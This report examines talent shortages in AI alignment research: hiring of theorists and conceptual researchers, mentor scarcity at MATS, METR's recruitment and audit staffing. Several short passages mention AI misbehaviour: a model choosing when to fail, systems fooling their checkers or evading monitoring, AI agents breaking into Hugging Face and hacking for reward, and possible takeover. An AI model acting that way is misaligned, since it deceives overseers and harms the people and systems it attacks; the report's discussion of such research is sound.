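Theory teams care much less about software skills than the employers in the previous section do. In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy sought one person to help her develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn. She required a record of mathematical research that included "proving non-trivial original theorems". The typical candidate would have a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, but she did not require one.

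ARC says that most of its successful candidates have a strong background in a subject like mathematics, physics or computer science, and that machine learning experience is welcome but optional. Most people start as visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks. In a 2025 listing, ARC described a hiring process that began with a three-hour test of maths and computer science puzzles and ended with a day on site. At the time, it had four permanent staff and expected to keep a third to a half of its visitors. Most salaries were between $150,000 and $400,000, so a good theorist can earn nearly as much as an engineer at Anthropic.

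LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is stricter about credentials. Its *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* listing requires a doctorate.

The mathematics these teams want depends on the problem. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a task needs, matters because many safety proposals have people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication. Complexity theorists ask which kinds of AI work are also much easier to check than to do, and whether a clever system could still fool the checker.

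Learning theory is about what a trained system will do in new situations. A standard result might guarantee that a model fails in at most one case in 1,000, assuming that failures are random. But Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that a sufficiently advanced model could choose when to fail, and might save its one failure for when it controls something important. Game theory is useful for similar reasons, because it studies agents who respond to one another's choices.

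UK AISI has tried to attract people with these skills through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities. The institute says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas that the safety community "currently underrates". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) that a core aim of the project was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theory working on safety, including people new to the subject.

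UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of those that applied. One grant went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and will apply this to controlling AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make it easier to predict which solution a training run will settle on.

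Many researchers will evidently apply for funding if it is offered. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* drew 800 applicants and awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million, totalling over £27 million. These totals don't show how many applicants were theorists, or whether the fund ran short of money or of good proposals. UK AISI had promised a second round for summer 2026, but now says on the project's home page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, so any mathematicians who were preparing to apply would have to look elsewhere.

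Jobs created by such grants can also be short-term and badly paid by the standards of AI companies. LSE's *Research Officer in Economic Theory and AI Alignment*, funded by a UK AISI grant, had a starting salary of £43,277 to £51,714 a year, with money guaranteed only until the end of 2027.

Employers that value theory also need other kinds of staff. UK AISI expects the argument that a system is safe to combine mathematical guarantees with other evidence. Its vacancy for an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* required applicants to have completed a project involving substantial engineering on leading language models. Timaeus, which builds on a branch of learning theory, advertised in April 2026 for experimentalists who understood enough of the theory to follow its research. When Christiano returned to ARC, the two posts he described in most detail were for a chief of staff and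 an engineer to automate its work.

### Working on an open problem

In September 2026, the mathematician Lionel Levine published his invitation to colleagues with no experience of AI safety. He organized it by branch of mathematics so that readers can find their own, and ended each section with unsolved problems.

One of the problems comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a video game agent to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

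An experimentalist might measure how often this happens and try ways of preventing it. Levine instead asks for a formula that predicts it in a simpler version of the game, played on a line. He trains a small network to copy perfect play, with the coin at the right-hand end except in a fraction ε of the episodes, where its position is random. Then he puts the coin on the agent's left. The formula should give the probability that the network moves right anyway, given ε, the network's size and how it receives the coin's position.

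A simplified version takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose ε is zero and the network just computes a score, b + ws, and moves right if the score is positive. The signal s is k when the coin is on the right and −k when it is on the left. The weight b is a fixed push to the right, and w makes the agent follow the coin.

In training the coin is always on the right, so s is always k. The standard training method, gradient descent, raises each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so whenever it adds 1 to b it adds k to w. Once it has added T to b, the weights are b₀ + T and w₀ + kT, where b₀ and w₀ are their random starting values. If the coin is now on the left, the score is

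(b₀ − kw₀) + (1 − k²)T.

The first part never changes, but T keeps growing for as long as training continues, because a slightly higher score always reduces the error a little on Levine's measure. The second part therefore eventually determines what the agent does. If k is 2, the second part is −3T and the agent turns left towards the coin. If k is ½, it is +¾T and the agent walks away from the coin. Both agents saw the same games and played them perfectly, and they differ only in the scale someone chose for recording the coin's position.

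Levine's general answer for simple networks of this kind is that the outcome depends on how the network receives its input, not on its random starting weights. The problem is open for networks with as few as two neurons.

Suppose each neuron computes its own b + ws and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a further weight and adds the two results. Let k be 2, for which the simpler network always found the coin, and say the first neuron starts with b = 0.2 and w = −0.5. In training its sum is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so it outputs zero. Because it has no effect on the score, gradient descent never changes it. When the coin moves left, the neuron's sum is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, so it outputs 1.2.

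The second neuron starts with b = 0.1, w = 0.5 and a positive output weight. In training, its sum is 1.1, and it alone determines the agent's direction. With the coin on the left, its sum is −0.9, which training only lowers, so it outputs zero. The agent's direction then depends only on the first neuron's output weight, a random number that training never changed. The agent moves right if that weight is positive and goes to the coin if it is negative.

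The easy answer fails once there are two neurons, and the starting weights matter after all. The full problem is to find the probability for every ε, network size and way of describing the coin's position.

Much of the skill lies in the steps before the algebra. Someone had to turn the question of whether an agent learned the right goal into a probability with a definite value, then simplify the game until part of the answer could be worked out. An experimentalist could train 10,000 two-neuron networks and count how many miss the coin, and a sensible theorist would probably do that too before trying to prove anything. But the count would hold for only one set-up, whereas a formula would also show what to change. It is unclear whether a proof about two neurons would help with a network of a trillion weights, and Levine offers his problems only as entry points.

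In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night, and Levine had an OpenAI model check which were really open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the basis of a public list. Precise problems may therefore be getting easier to produce, which would leave theorists with the harder job of choosing the ones that matter.

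### Why few organisations hire them

Few of the employers MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted conceptual researchers, and most small non-profits already had a founder's idea to pursue. When yams and colleagues asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of such people didn't have good ones. Even some very well-known conceptual researchers would be a poor fit at an organisation whose leaders did not share their views.

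Unproven conceptual researchers are also hard to judge. An experimentalist can point to papers, code and a fast time on a programming test. A few interviewees thought tests of programming or general intelligence would identify conceptual researchers too, but most trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks. If five experts each spend four hours with each of 50 candidates, that takes 1,000 hours in total, about half a working year for one of the people the field can least spare.

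ARC can recruit theorists from outside the field. A proof is either right or wrong, and an employer can use three hours of puzzles to learn something useful about a mathematician who has never thought about AI. yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire conceptual researchers from outside the field, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it.

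Conceptual researchers also take a long time to become productive, and they produce little in the meantime. They have to learn many competing accounts of the problem and get criticism of their own from experts, most of whom are busy and work in places that outsiders can't easily enter. Some develop theories about superintelligent systems that no experiment can yet confirm or refute, so neither they nor their employer can tell whether the years of work were useful.

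Temperament can also be an obstacle. Several growing organisations told MATS that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These organisations already had leaders to supply the vision and needed staff who could work with others.

Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become conceptual researchers, and yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. There was no surplus of experienced researchers with a record of good ideas, and most organisations said they would make an exception for such a person. Universities also rated conceptual researchers more highly than companies or small non-profits did.

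### Whether vacancies show what the field lacks

Someone who agrees with Wentworth can accept all of this and still think the field is short of new ideas. Employers advertise for people to help with work they have already chosen, so organisations with experimental agendas will advertise for experimentalists whether or not those agendas can succeed. They won't advertise for someone with an approach nobody has thought of yet. Such a person is more likely to start an organisation than to join one, as the founders of many small non-profits did. Employers may therefore have no use for a second founder even if the field needs several more.

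According to the summary in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thinks the field's biggest mistake was failing to see that science advances by developing new concepts, which link together and replace the old ones. If that is how progress happens, people working within the old concepts are poorly placed to say whom the field needs.

Vacancies are still a good guide for newcomers who need a job or a grant within a year or so. They can mislead about the field as a whole, but that doesn't show that it needs more theorists, since the same reasoning would support a hidden need for any profession that employers ignore. The case for theorists also requires reasons to expect that present methods will fail and that theorists would do better. Christiano offers both, though his figures are guesses. The Alignment Project is a little more persuasive,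 because its backers put £27 million behind their judgement of what others neglect. They may be biased, since in 2025 UK AISI described its alignment team as including complexity, game and learning theorists, who could be expected to find those subjects underrated.

### The view that present methods may be enough

Some researchers now doubt that the field needs a new approach. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

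Optimists about alignment have two main reasons for their view. Language models seem to pick up a fair understanding of human values from the large amount of human writing they learn from, whereas people once feared they would have to teach those values by trial and error. Progress has also been gradual, so developers can correct one model's mistakes in the next. If both trends continue, a theorist hired today might spend five years on a problem that ordinary work solves in the meantime.

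An older essay, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, took a similar view of theory. It described ARC's research as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs", and noted that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks. That is a fair description of how developers made models more capable, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Developers can see at once from a model's scores when a trick fails to improve it, but they may never notice when one fails to make it honest.

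Several people who work on current methods don't think those methods are enough either. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, said that methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that much of this would start to fail once models far exceeded human ability.

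These exchanges took place before July 2026, when a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks nothing conceptually new has to happen between a model that hacks a website for reward and a smarter one that tries to take over a government, because the behaviour is the same. An optimist could reply that people discovered the break-in, survived it and learned from it, as Garriga-Alonso had said they would.

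A critic commenting on *Returning to ARC* thought even Christiano was too hopeful about present methods. The critic argued that most of what developers call alignment amounts to more reinforcement learning in situations loosely connected with good behaviour. The critic also said that the recent hacking incidents had happened at roughly similar rates in every company's models, regardless of how much the company had invested in alignment.

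Christiano replied that developers were nowhere near the limits of existing methods, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his own. He thinks it fairly likely that an AI system takes over because developers apply present methods badly, even though those methods could have worked in principle. An engineer who makes a monitor work reliably would do more to prevent that than another theorist would. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

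## The case that senior supervision is the constraint

New engineers and new theorists both need someone experienced to supervise their first years of research, and many people in the field think that such supervisors are scarcer than applicants. If so, an employer that badly wants more researchers can still turn good ones away because nobody on the team has time to supervise them.

### Early versions of the claim

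The argument began outside misalignment research. In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed the leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The median leader said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet these organisations hired slowly and rejected applicants who looked qualified.

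*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (80,000 Hours, 2018) tried to explain why. The leaders had put a financial value on people they had already found, trained and come to trust. A new person would first take up a lot of senior staff time, and an organisation with fewer than 30 people has a limited number of management slots. Such an organisation might pay a great deal for someone who could start work without much oversight and far less for someone who couldn't. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* adds that several organisations in the 2018 survey said they were short of neither money nor skills, and suggests that management capacity may have held them back.

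In February 2021, *Followup to Dealing with Network Constraints* offered a guess that management was the movement's biggest bottleneck, with mentorship a close second. The best mentors were already busy, and mentoring newcomers took time from their other valuable work. People with more free time knew less and might pass on their own mistakes. The post proposed training future mentors, which takes years. One reader disagreed, writing that plenty of people mentor well when a programme finds them someone to mentor, but stop when the programme ends. If so, the movement mostly lacked a way to match mentors with newcomers.

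Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, tried an arrangement of this kind for alignment research. According to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, an outside group, SERI, handled the interviews and logistics so that he could mentor more people than he could have alone. He took on 14 participants and talked to each for half an hour a week. He then cut the group to seven and gave each an hour a week, so both stages took seven hours of his week. Another interviewee in the same post said that few people in the field could both do alignment research and manage others, as the head of a university laboratory does, and that these skills take time to develop.

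An August 2023 answer to *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?* pointed out that AI safety was too young to have many established researchers, while many newcomers wanted to learn from them.

### How a shortage of supervisors would affect hiring

Teichman's late-2025 study for MATS contains the fullest version of the argument. Its first point is that senior researchers have limited time, so each can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, even at an organisation with money to hire more.

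Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme told Rocket and colleagues that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each of them, and an average of three. A mentor with eight fellows could therefore spend 16 to 24 hours a week on them, unless the fellows met as a group. Of the mentors, 95% said that taking on one more fellow would slow progress on their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other fellows.

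Teichman concluded that teams with so little time to spare hire only people who need little guidance. A hypothetical example shows why this can be sensible. A research lead has six hours a week for supervision. Brilliant but inexperienced applicants would each do ten units of useful work a month with three hours of guidance a week, while good, more independent applicants would each do eight units with one hour. The lead can supervise two of the brilliant applicants, who would produce 20 units in total, or six of the independent ones, who would produce 48. The brilliant applicants would be the better choice if the lead had unlimited time and a fixed number of posts.

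The employer then has to find out who can work independently. Interviews and publications don't show this very well, since a paper may owe a lot to the applicant's supervisor. If the employer misjudges an applicant, someone who turns out to need three hours of supervision a week takes the time the lead had set aside for three people. According to MATS, employers therefore rely most on having worked with the applicant themselves, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. They learn little from ordinary academic references, since professors tend to praise all their students highly.

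Relying on trusted recommendations leaves out capable people whom nobody in the field knows. They can't get a recommendation without working alongside an established researcher, and established researchers are reluctant to take on someone who doesn't have one. Fellowships offer a way in because mentors can watch someone work for months. People who never get in don't learn to supervise others, which helps sustain the shortage of supervisors.

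Some support for this comes from outside MATS. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Their main difficulty was finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work independently. Few applicants had five years in the field, so employers also considered people with an excellent record on similar work elsewhere.

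But employers can have other reasons to be selective. The first reason Rocket and colleagues gave for making the MATS application so difficult was their belief that a few exceptional people would account for most of the programme's impact. An employer that believes this will reject nearly everyone, however many supervisors it has. 80,000 Hours also warned in 2018 that one disgruntled employee can undo the work of several good hires. A high bar is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of supervisors. The stronger evidence is that interviewees gave this shortage as their reason, although Teichman presents his findings as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many people said so.

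### How fast the supply of supervisors could grow

A simple model with invented numbers shows how long such a shortage might last. Suppose the field has 100 supervisors. Each guides three juniors at a time, juniors need three years of guidance, and one junior in five then becomes a supervisor. About 100 of the 300 juniors finish each year and 20 of those become supervisors, so the supply of supervisors grows by 20% a year.

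In general, if each supervisor guides m juniors for T years and a share p of them become supervisors, the yearly growth rate is

g = mp/T

and the supply doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. With m = 3, p = 0.2 and T = 3, that is about 3.8 years. If each supervisor guides four juniors instead, growth rises to about 27% a year and the doubling time falls to 2.9 years.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
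|---|---|---|
| Three juniors, three years, one in five becomes a supervisor | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Four juniors each | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Two years of guidance | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Two juniors in five become supervisors | 40% | 2.1 years |
| One junior in ten becomes a supervisor | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Four juniors each, but only 15% become supervisors | 20% | 3.8 years |
| One supervisor in ten leaves each year | 10% | 7.3 years |

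These figures are slightly too optimistic, because juniors who finish this year started three years ago, when there were fewer supervisors to take them on. Allowing for that delay cuts the growth rate in the first row to about 17% and lengthens the doubling time to 4.4 years.

The formula gives m, p and 1/T equal weight, so raising any of them by a third has the same effect. The share of juniors who become supervisors still matters most, because nobody knows it even roughly. Three juniors per supervisor is realistic. In MATS's winter 2024–25 programme, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, and few mentors could guide 12 people well. Most juniors are also very unlikely to learn to lead research in six months. But the share who become supervisors could plausibly be one in 20 or two in five. At one in 20, the supply of supervisors would take about 14 years to double.

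The best available evidence on how many fellows could learn to supervise is indirect. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme assessed 56 fellows for Rocket and colleagues, and thought 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team and 16% could found a new research organisation. Founding an organisation is probably harder than supervising three people, so more than 16% might be able to learn to supervise. But many people who could supervise never will, because they prefer their own research or leave the field.

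The share of juniors who become supervisors also depends on how many juniors each supervisor has. If taking on a fourth junior leaves less attention for each and lowers that share from 20% to 15%, the extra junior adds nothing to the future supply of supervisors. A programme could expand every year and place its graduates in good jobs but still do little about the shortage if few of them go on to supervise others.

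The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. As long as every supervisor is fully occupied, another thousand applicants will produce more supervisors only if the extra choice lets teams pick people who are more likely to become supervisors. A young person who joins the field now to relieve the shortage may take a place that someone equally promising would have filled.

Another assumption of the model is that all new supervisors come from the field's own juniors. If ten experienced people a year joined from outside the field and could supervise at once, the original 100 supervisors would become 130 after a year, 166 after two and 209 after three. Such people may exist. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to join the field. Some could presumably manage people well from their first week, but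 they would need longer to learn which alignment projects are worth doing. They would be most useful to organisations that already have a strong research lead.

### How much time research managers save

Supervisors could also guide more juniors if someone else did part of the work. MATS tested this in late 2023 with one of its mentors, Ethan Perez. A research manager met each of his fellows weekly to discuss progress, obstacles and how much computing time the project needed, and to collect any feedback for Perez, then sent him a weekly report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS offered the service more widely that winter.

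The results are more than two years old, but they quantify a benefit that people usually just assert. The median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over the ten weeks and getting 10% more done, and would have accepted a $3,000 grant in place of the service.

Four hours is a small saving, since one fellow takes about 20 hours of a mentor's time over ten weeks, at two hours a week. Five typical mentors would have to combine their savings to guide one more fellow. The average saving was 8.9 hours, which is still less than half of what one fellow needs. The 10% is also hard to reconcile with the four hours, which are only 1% of ten 40-hour weeks. The mentors may have been thinking only of what they achieved as mentors, or they may have been guessing.

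Research managers saved mentors little time partly because they did a lot of work that mentors would otherwise have left undone. 57% of mentors said they would "probably not" have given fellows this support themselves. The median fellow gained ten extra productive hours, and fellows together gained about 1,200, compared with about 130 for all the mentors who answered. In the model, research managers may improve p more than m, by helping each junior learn faster and avoid problems.

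These figures look poor compared with the view in the earlier MATS study that one manager makes room for five to ten more experimentalists, but the jobs were different. yams was describing managers who could take responsibility for a team, while the MATS research managers supported fellows whose mentors still directed the research. That winter, most mentors also had fewer fellows than they had asked for, so they had little chance to use the time saved to take on more.

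Research managers are scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls them particularly difficult to find, even among senior research staff. When MATS asked mentors which skills their research managers could develop, 40% suggested more research experience. If the job requires someone who could nearly be a mentor, hiring research managers to relieve the shortage of supervision will partly draw on people who might otherwise become mentors.

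### Plenty of volunteers, fewer trusted mentors

MATS's own records support the claim less well than its interviews do. In its account of how it hoped to reduce risk from AI, MATS named mentor time as the limiting constraint. But in winter 2023–24 the binding constraint was a shortage of money. Most mentors got fewer fellows than they wanted, so some mentor time went unused. MATS had already cut the fellows' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and Rocket and colleagues estimated that this alone paid for about 18 more people in a cohort of 63.

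A year later, 87 people applied to mentor in the winter 2024–25 MATS programme. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for 80. Another 115 people applied to mentor in summer 2025. The reader who argued in 2021 that good mentors mainly needed a programme to match them with newcomers seems to have been at least partly right, since MATS provided one, along with funding, housing and office space, and many people applied to mentor.

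MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. This suggests that the field trusts far fewer people to mentor than are willing to, which would fit the argument that senior supervision is the constraint. A team can't solve a shortage of supervisors by assigning newcomers to whoever is available.

The 27% is still an imperfect measure of trust. In winter 2024–25, 12 advisers from research organisations, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the would-be mentors from one to ten, with a median of four advisers rating each. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged seven or more, and chose some of those between five and seven to broaden the range of research. It set those thresholds partly to match its 80 places, so with money for 160 fellows it might have accepted some of the people it rejected.

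The advisers were judging research directions as well as skill in guiding people. MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants who worked on oversight and control, but only 7 of 24 who worked on interpretability. It had already decided it had too many interpretability projects, so some of the 17 applicants it rejected in that field may be good supervisors.

Events after the selection are more direct evidence of a shortage of mentors. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so MATS gave places to other mentors and added more from its waiting list. It still ended up with 77 fellows, three short of its target, even though mentors had originally applied for nearly three times as many places as it had. Late changes of plan may explain some of the shortfall, but MATS should have been able to fill three places if it had known many more mentors it was happy to use.

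### Employers with a different problem

Some employers told Teichman that internal headcount rules, rather than a lack of supervision, stopped their teams from growing. These were larger, well-established organisations whose teams clearly had the capacity to take on more people. MATS treats them as an exception and doesn't say how many there were. The exception could matter a lot if it includes the big AI companies, because a few such employers account for a large part of the field. Neither a fellowship nor a new supervisor would help a team held back by headcount rules to grow, because it needs permission from its own management.

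Other surveys also find a shortage of senior people, but mostly outside research supervision. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 leaders of organisations working on AI risk found it hardest to hire people who could be great chiefs of staff, had policy experience, spoke Mandarin, or were European citizens who knew about AI. Research supervisors weren't on the list. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which employers struggled most to fill senior posts in management and operations, including chief operating officer, chief of staff, and senior programme or people manager.

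These surveys cover policy groups as well as research teams, so they don't refute the claim about misalignment research. A shortage of operations staff may also cause the shortage of supervision. If the head of a small research organisation spends ten hours a week on contracts, budgets and recruitment, a good chief of staff could free enough of that time for them to guide several more juniors. Advertising for a senior researcher would be a slow and expensive way to fix that organisation's lack of supervision.

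Job advertisements are limited evidence, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the field. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety and security posts on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Only 148 of the posts, or 4%, called for both research and management skills. Among posts that called for research skills, about 9% also called for management skills. Of 349 leadership posts, 8.6% listed research as one of the main skills.

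These figures could mean that few employers are looking for research supervisors, or that many such jobs are missing from the data. According to the analysis, senior posts are probably heavily under-represented, because organisations fill some jobs without advertising them. Senior jobs are especially likely to be missing if employers fill them mainly through trusted colleagues, as Teichman's interviewees said.

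*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for. If a lack of supervised places were all that kept capable newcomers out, these programmes would fill every place. Selectors may be setting the bar too high or missing good applicants, or there may be fewer capable applicants than the number of applications suggests. Some programmes may also have desks and stipends to spare but no mentor willing to take another fellow.

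### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the support for the supervision argument comes from a small group of people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, published in May 2026, concludes that the field has many young researchers but too few seniors to guide them. Its author warns that the review relies heavily on a few sources, especially MATS and its co-founder Ryan Kidd, and on staff at the large funder Coefficient Giving for the part about grantmaking. For the shortage of research mentors, she mainly cites Teichman's study and says that BlueDot's research confirmed it, so the three sources together rest mostly on two sets of interviews.

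MATS also stands to benefit if supervision is the constraint, because it provides newcomers with mentors and employers with the trusted recommendations that, on this account, they need most. That would make MATS one of the best things a donor could fund, and Teichman's study ends by mentioning that the programme is accepting donations. BlueDot's article ends by inviting readers to take its free course, which it says employers regard as a strong sign of motivation. These interests can matter even if neither organisation distorted anything. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose which organisations to interview, and people who already work with a mentoring programme may be more inclined than others to think that the field lacks mentoring.

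MATS has unusually good access to employers, and it reported the headcount exception and the winter when money ran out, though neither helps its case. It has been less thorough in checking its forecasts. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not explicitly assessed it. He thought its predictions had been right in direction and proposed revisiting the new predictions in two years.

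## The case that the field needs more people

Some employers want many more applicants, though these would make little difference if misalignment teams are held back by a lack of senior supervision. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own and whether they can evade monitoring. In the summer of 2026, she told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow but couldn't find enough people to hire. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, she would ideally make the team many times larger.

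Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR researcher Neev Parikh said a shortage of talent already limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how AI systems reason internally. He said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as much talent.

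### Whether money can buy more researchers

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would pay 35 people its top advertised salary for about four years, so METR can afford to hire more people.

But a shortage of people is hard to separate from a shortage of money. In an undated appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes called growing the team METR's "central constraint" and added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree. METR wants to hire people who might otherwise work for the big AI companies, where pay was rising steeply.

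METR's president, Chris Painter, says its salaries are close to those at the leading AI companies, but it has no shares to offer. Someone who leaves a fast-growing company for METR may give up a lot of money even if the salary is the same. METR also doesn't accept donations from the leading AI companies or their staff, because it wants to judge the companies independently. Painter thinks more company employees might join if governments set clear rules for AI oversight, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, some of the people the field needs already have the skills but work elsewhere.

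Britain's AI Security Institute is also well funded by the standards of this field. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express, says it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, or about £660,000 per employee, though a good part of that presumably goes on computing and grants to outside researchers.

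The AI Security Institute's vacancies give some idea of whom it lacks. One version of its job board listed eight openings. Four were expressions of interest, including one for a research director, which let an employer collect names without promising a post. Three others were for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and someone to lead the alignment team's work on risks from AI agents. An employer short of people in general would probably advertise for beginners as well, unless it had nobody free to train them.

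But lead posts don't always require long experience. Xander Davies, who is 25, runs the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

### Rare people and large numbers

METR is choosy too. Its *Careers* page lists what candidates can expect, which is some combination of a coding test, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the work tests and the trial. It probably wouldn't put this much effort into hiring if any competent programmer could do the job.

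A shortage of rare people can still be a reason to attract more people. If an employer considers N candidates, a share r of them can do the job, and it manages to identify and hire a share s of those, it makes

H = N × r × s

hires. Suppose one candidate in 500 is good enough and the employer hires half of the good ones. From 5,000 candidates it gets five people. To get 50, it has to consider 50,000 candidates, or become much better at attracting and recognising the right ones.

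This works only if r and s do not fall as N grows. A broad recruiting campaign may bring in people who are less suited to the work, and someone has to read every application. At ten minutes each, 50,000 applications would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person. AI tools make this worse because anyone can now produce a polished application in minutes, so employers learn less from what candidates write and rely more on people they already know.

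The number of people matters most for work that many have to do at the same time, and independent auditing of AI companies is the clearest case. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Legislators were still negotiating the bill's final text in mid-November 2026. Illinois passed a lighter auditing law in July.

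Suppose such a law covered five companies and led to 15 evaluations a year, each taking eight people two months. The evaluations would take 240 person-months a year, or 20 people working full-time. That is more than half of METR's staff, and it doesn't include any time for research. Better supervision might make each evaluation quicker, but the same eight people still couldn't work at two companies at once.

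Irwin's interviewees think too few people have the skills to staff such a demanding regime. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told her that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related ones about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable. Two members of Congress are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the work until there are enough independent auditors.

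Audits also follow much the same procedure at each company, so training people to do them should be easier than training people for open-ended research. The supervision argument is weaker for audits, although someone experienced still has to design the tests and notice when a model gets around them.

### A search among three million consultants

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for people who could help the field grow quickly in IT consultancies, which build and run computer systems for other organisations. They started from the belief that access to technical talent is the bottleneck in AI safety. The idea was to pay whole teams to do safety research under contract instead of recruiting people one by one. Coefficient Giving funded the study and was to fund a two-month alignment project for firms that did well.

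Schons and colleagues screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, with about 3.27 million employees in total. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that 1,121 of these employees had the skills for technical machine-learning research, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. That is about one employee in 2,900, but nearly twice the 620 technical staff in one estimate of the whole AI safety field in 2025.

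Someone counted only if they could build and train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and find out why a training run had gone wrong. They also had to be able to read research papers, plan how to implement the ideas in them, and explain their progress clearly. These criteria describe a research engineer well, but they don't require knowledge of misalignment or the ability to choose a research question.

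Two people rated 585 profiles by hand, and the researchers used these ratings to test three keyword searches and three language models. Combined, the six methods recognised 79% of the qualified people and correctly rejected 93% of the others. Almost nobody in a consultancy qualifies, so most of the people a test this accurate picked out there would be unqualified. If 1,121 people out of 3.27 million qualify, it would pick out 887 of them, along with about 242,000 people who don't.

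The estimate therefore depends heavily on how common such people are to begin with, which the researchers had to assume. They assumed an average of 10% in the smallest firms and 0.1% in the largest, and adjusted these figures using the profiles. The rule for a single profile is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is about 10.7 for someone the combined test picks out. In a small firm the odds start at 1 to 9, so that person has about a 54% chance of being qualified. In a giant firm the odds start at 1 to 999, and someone with an identical profile has about a 1% chance.

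| Size of firm | Firms | Share assumed beforehand | Estimated share | Estimated people (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 staff | 284 | 10% | 2.6% | 166 (28–420) |
| 100 to 999 | 76 | 5% | 1.7% | 398 (134–823) |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 23 | 1% | 0.2% | 154 (32–446) |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 0.1% | under 0.05% | 401 (57–1,474) |

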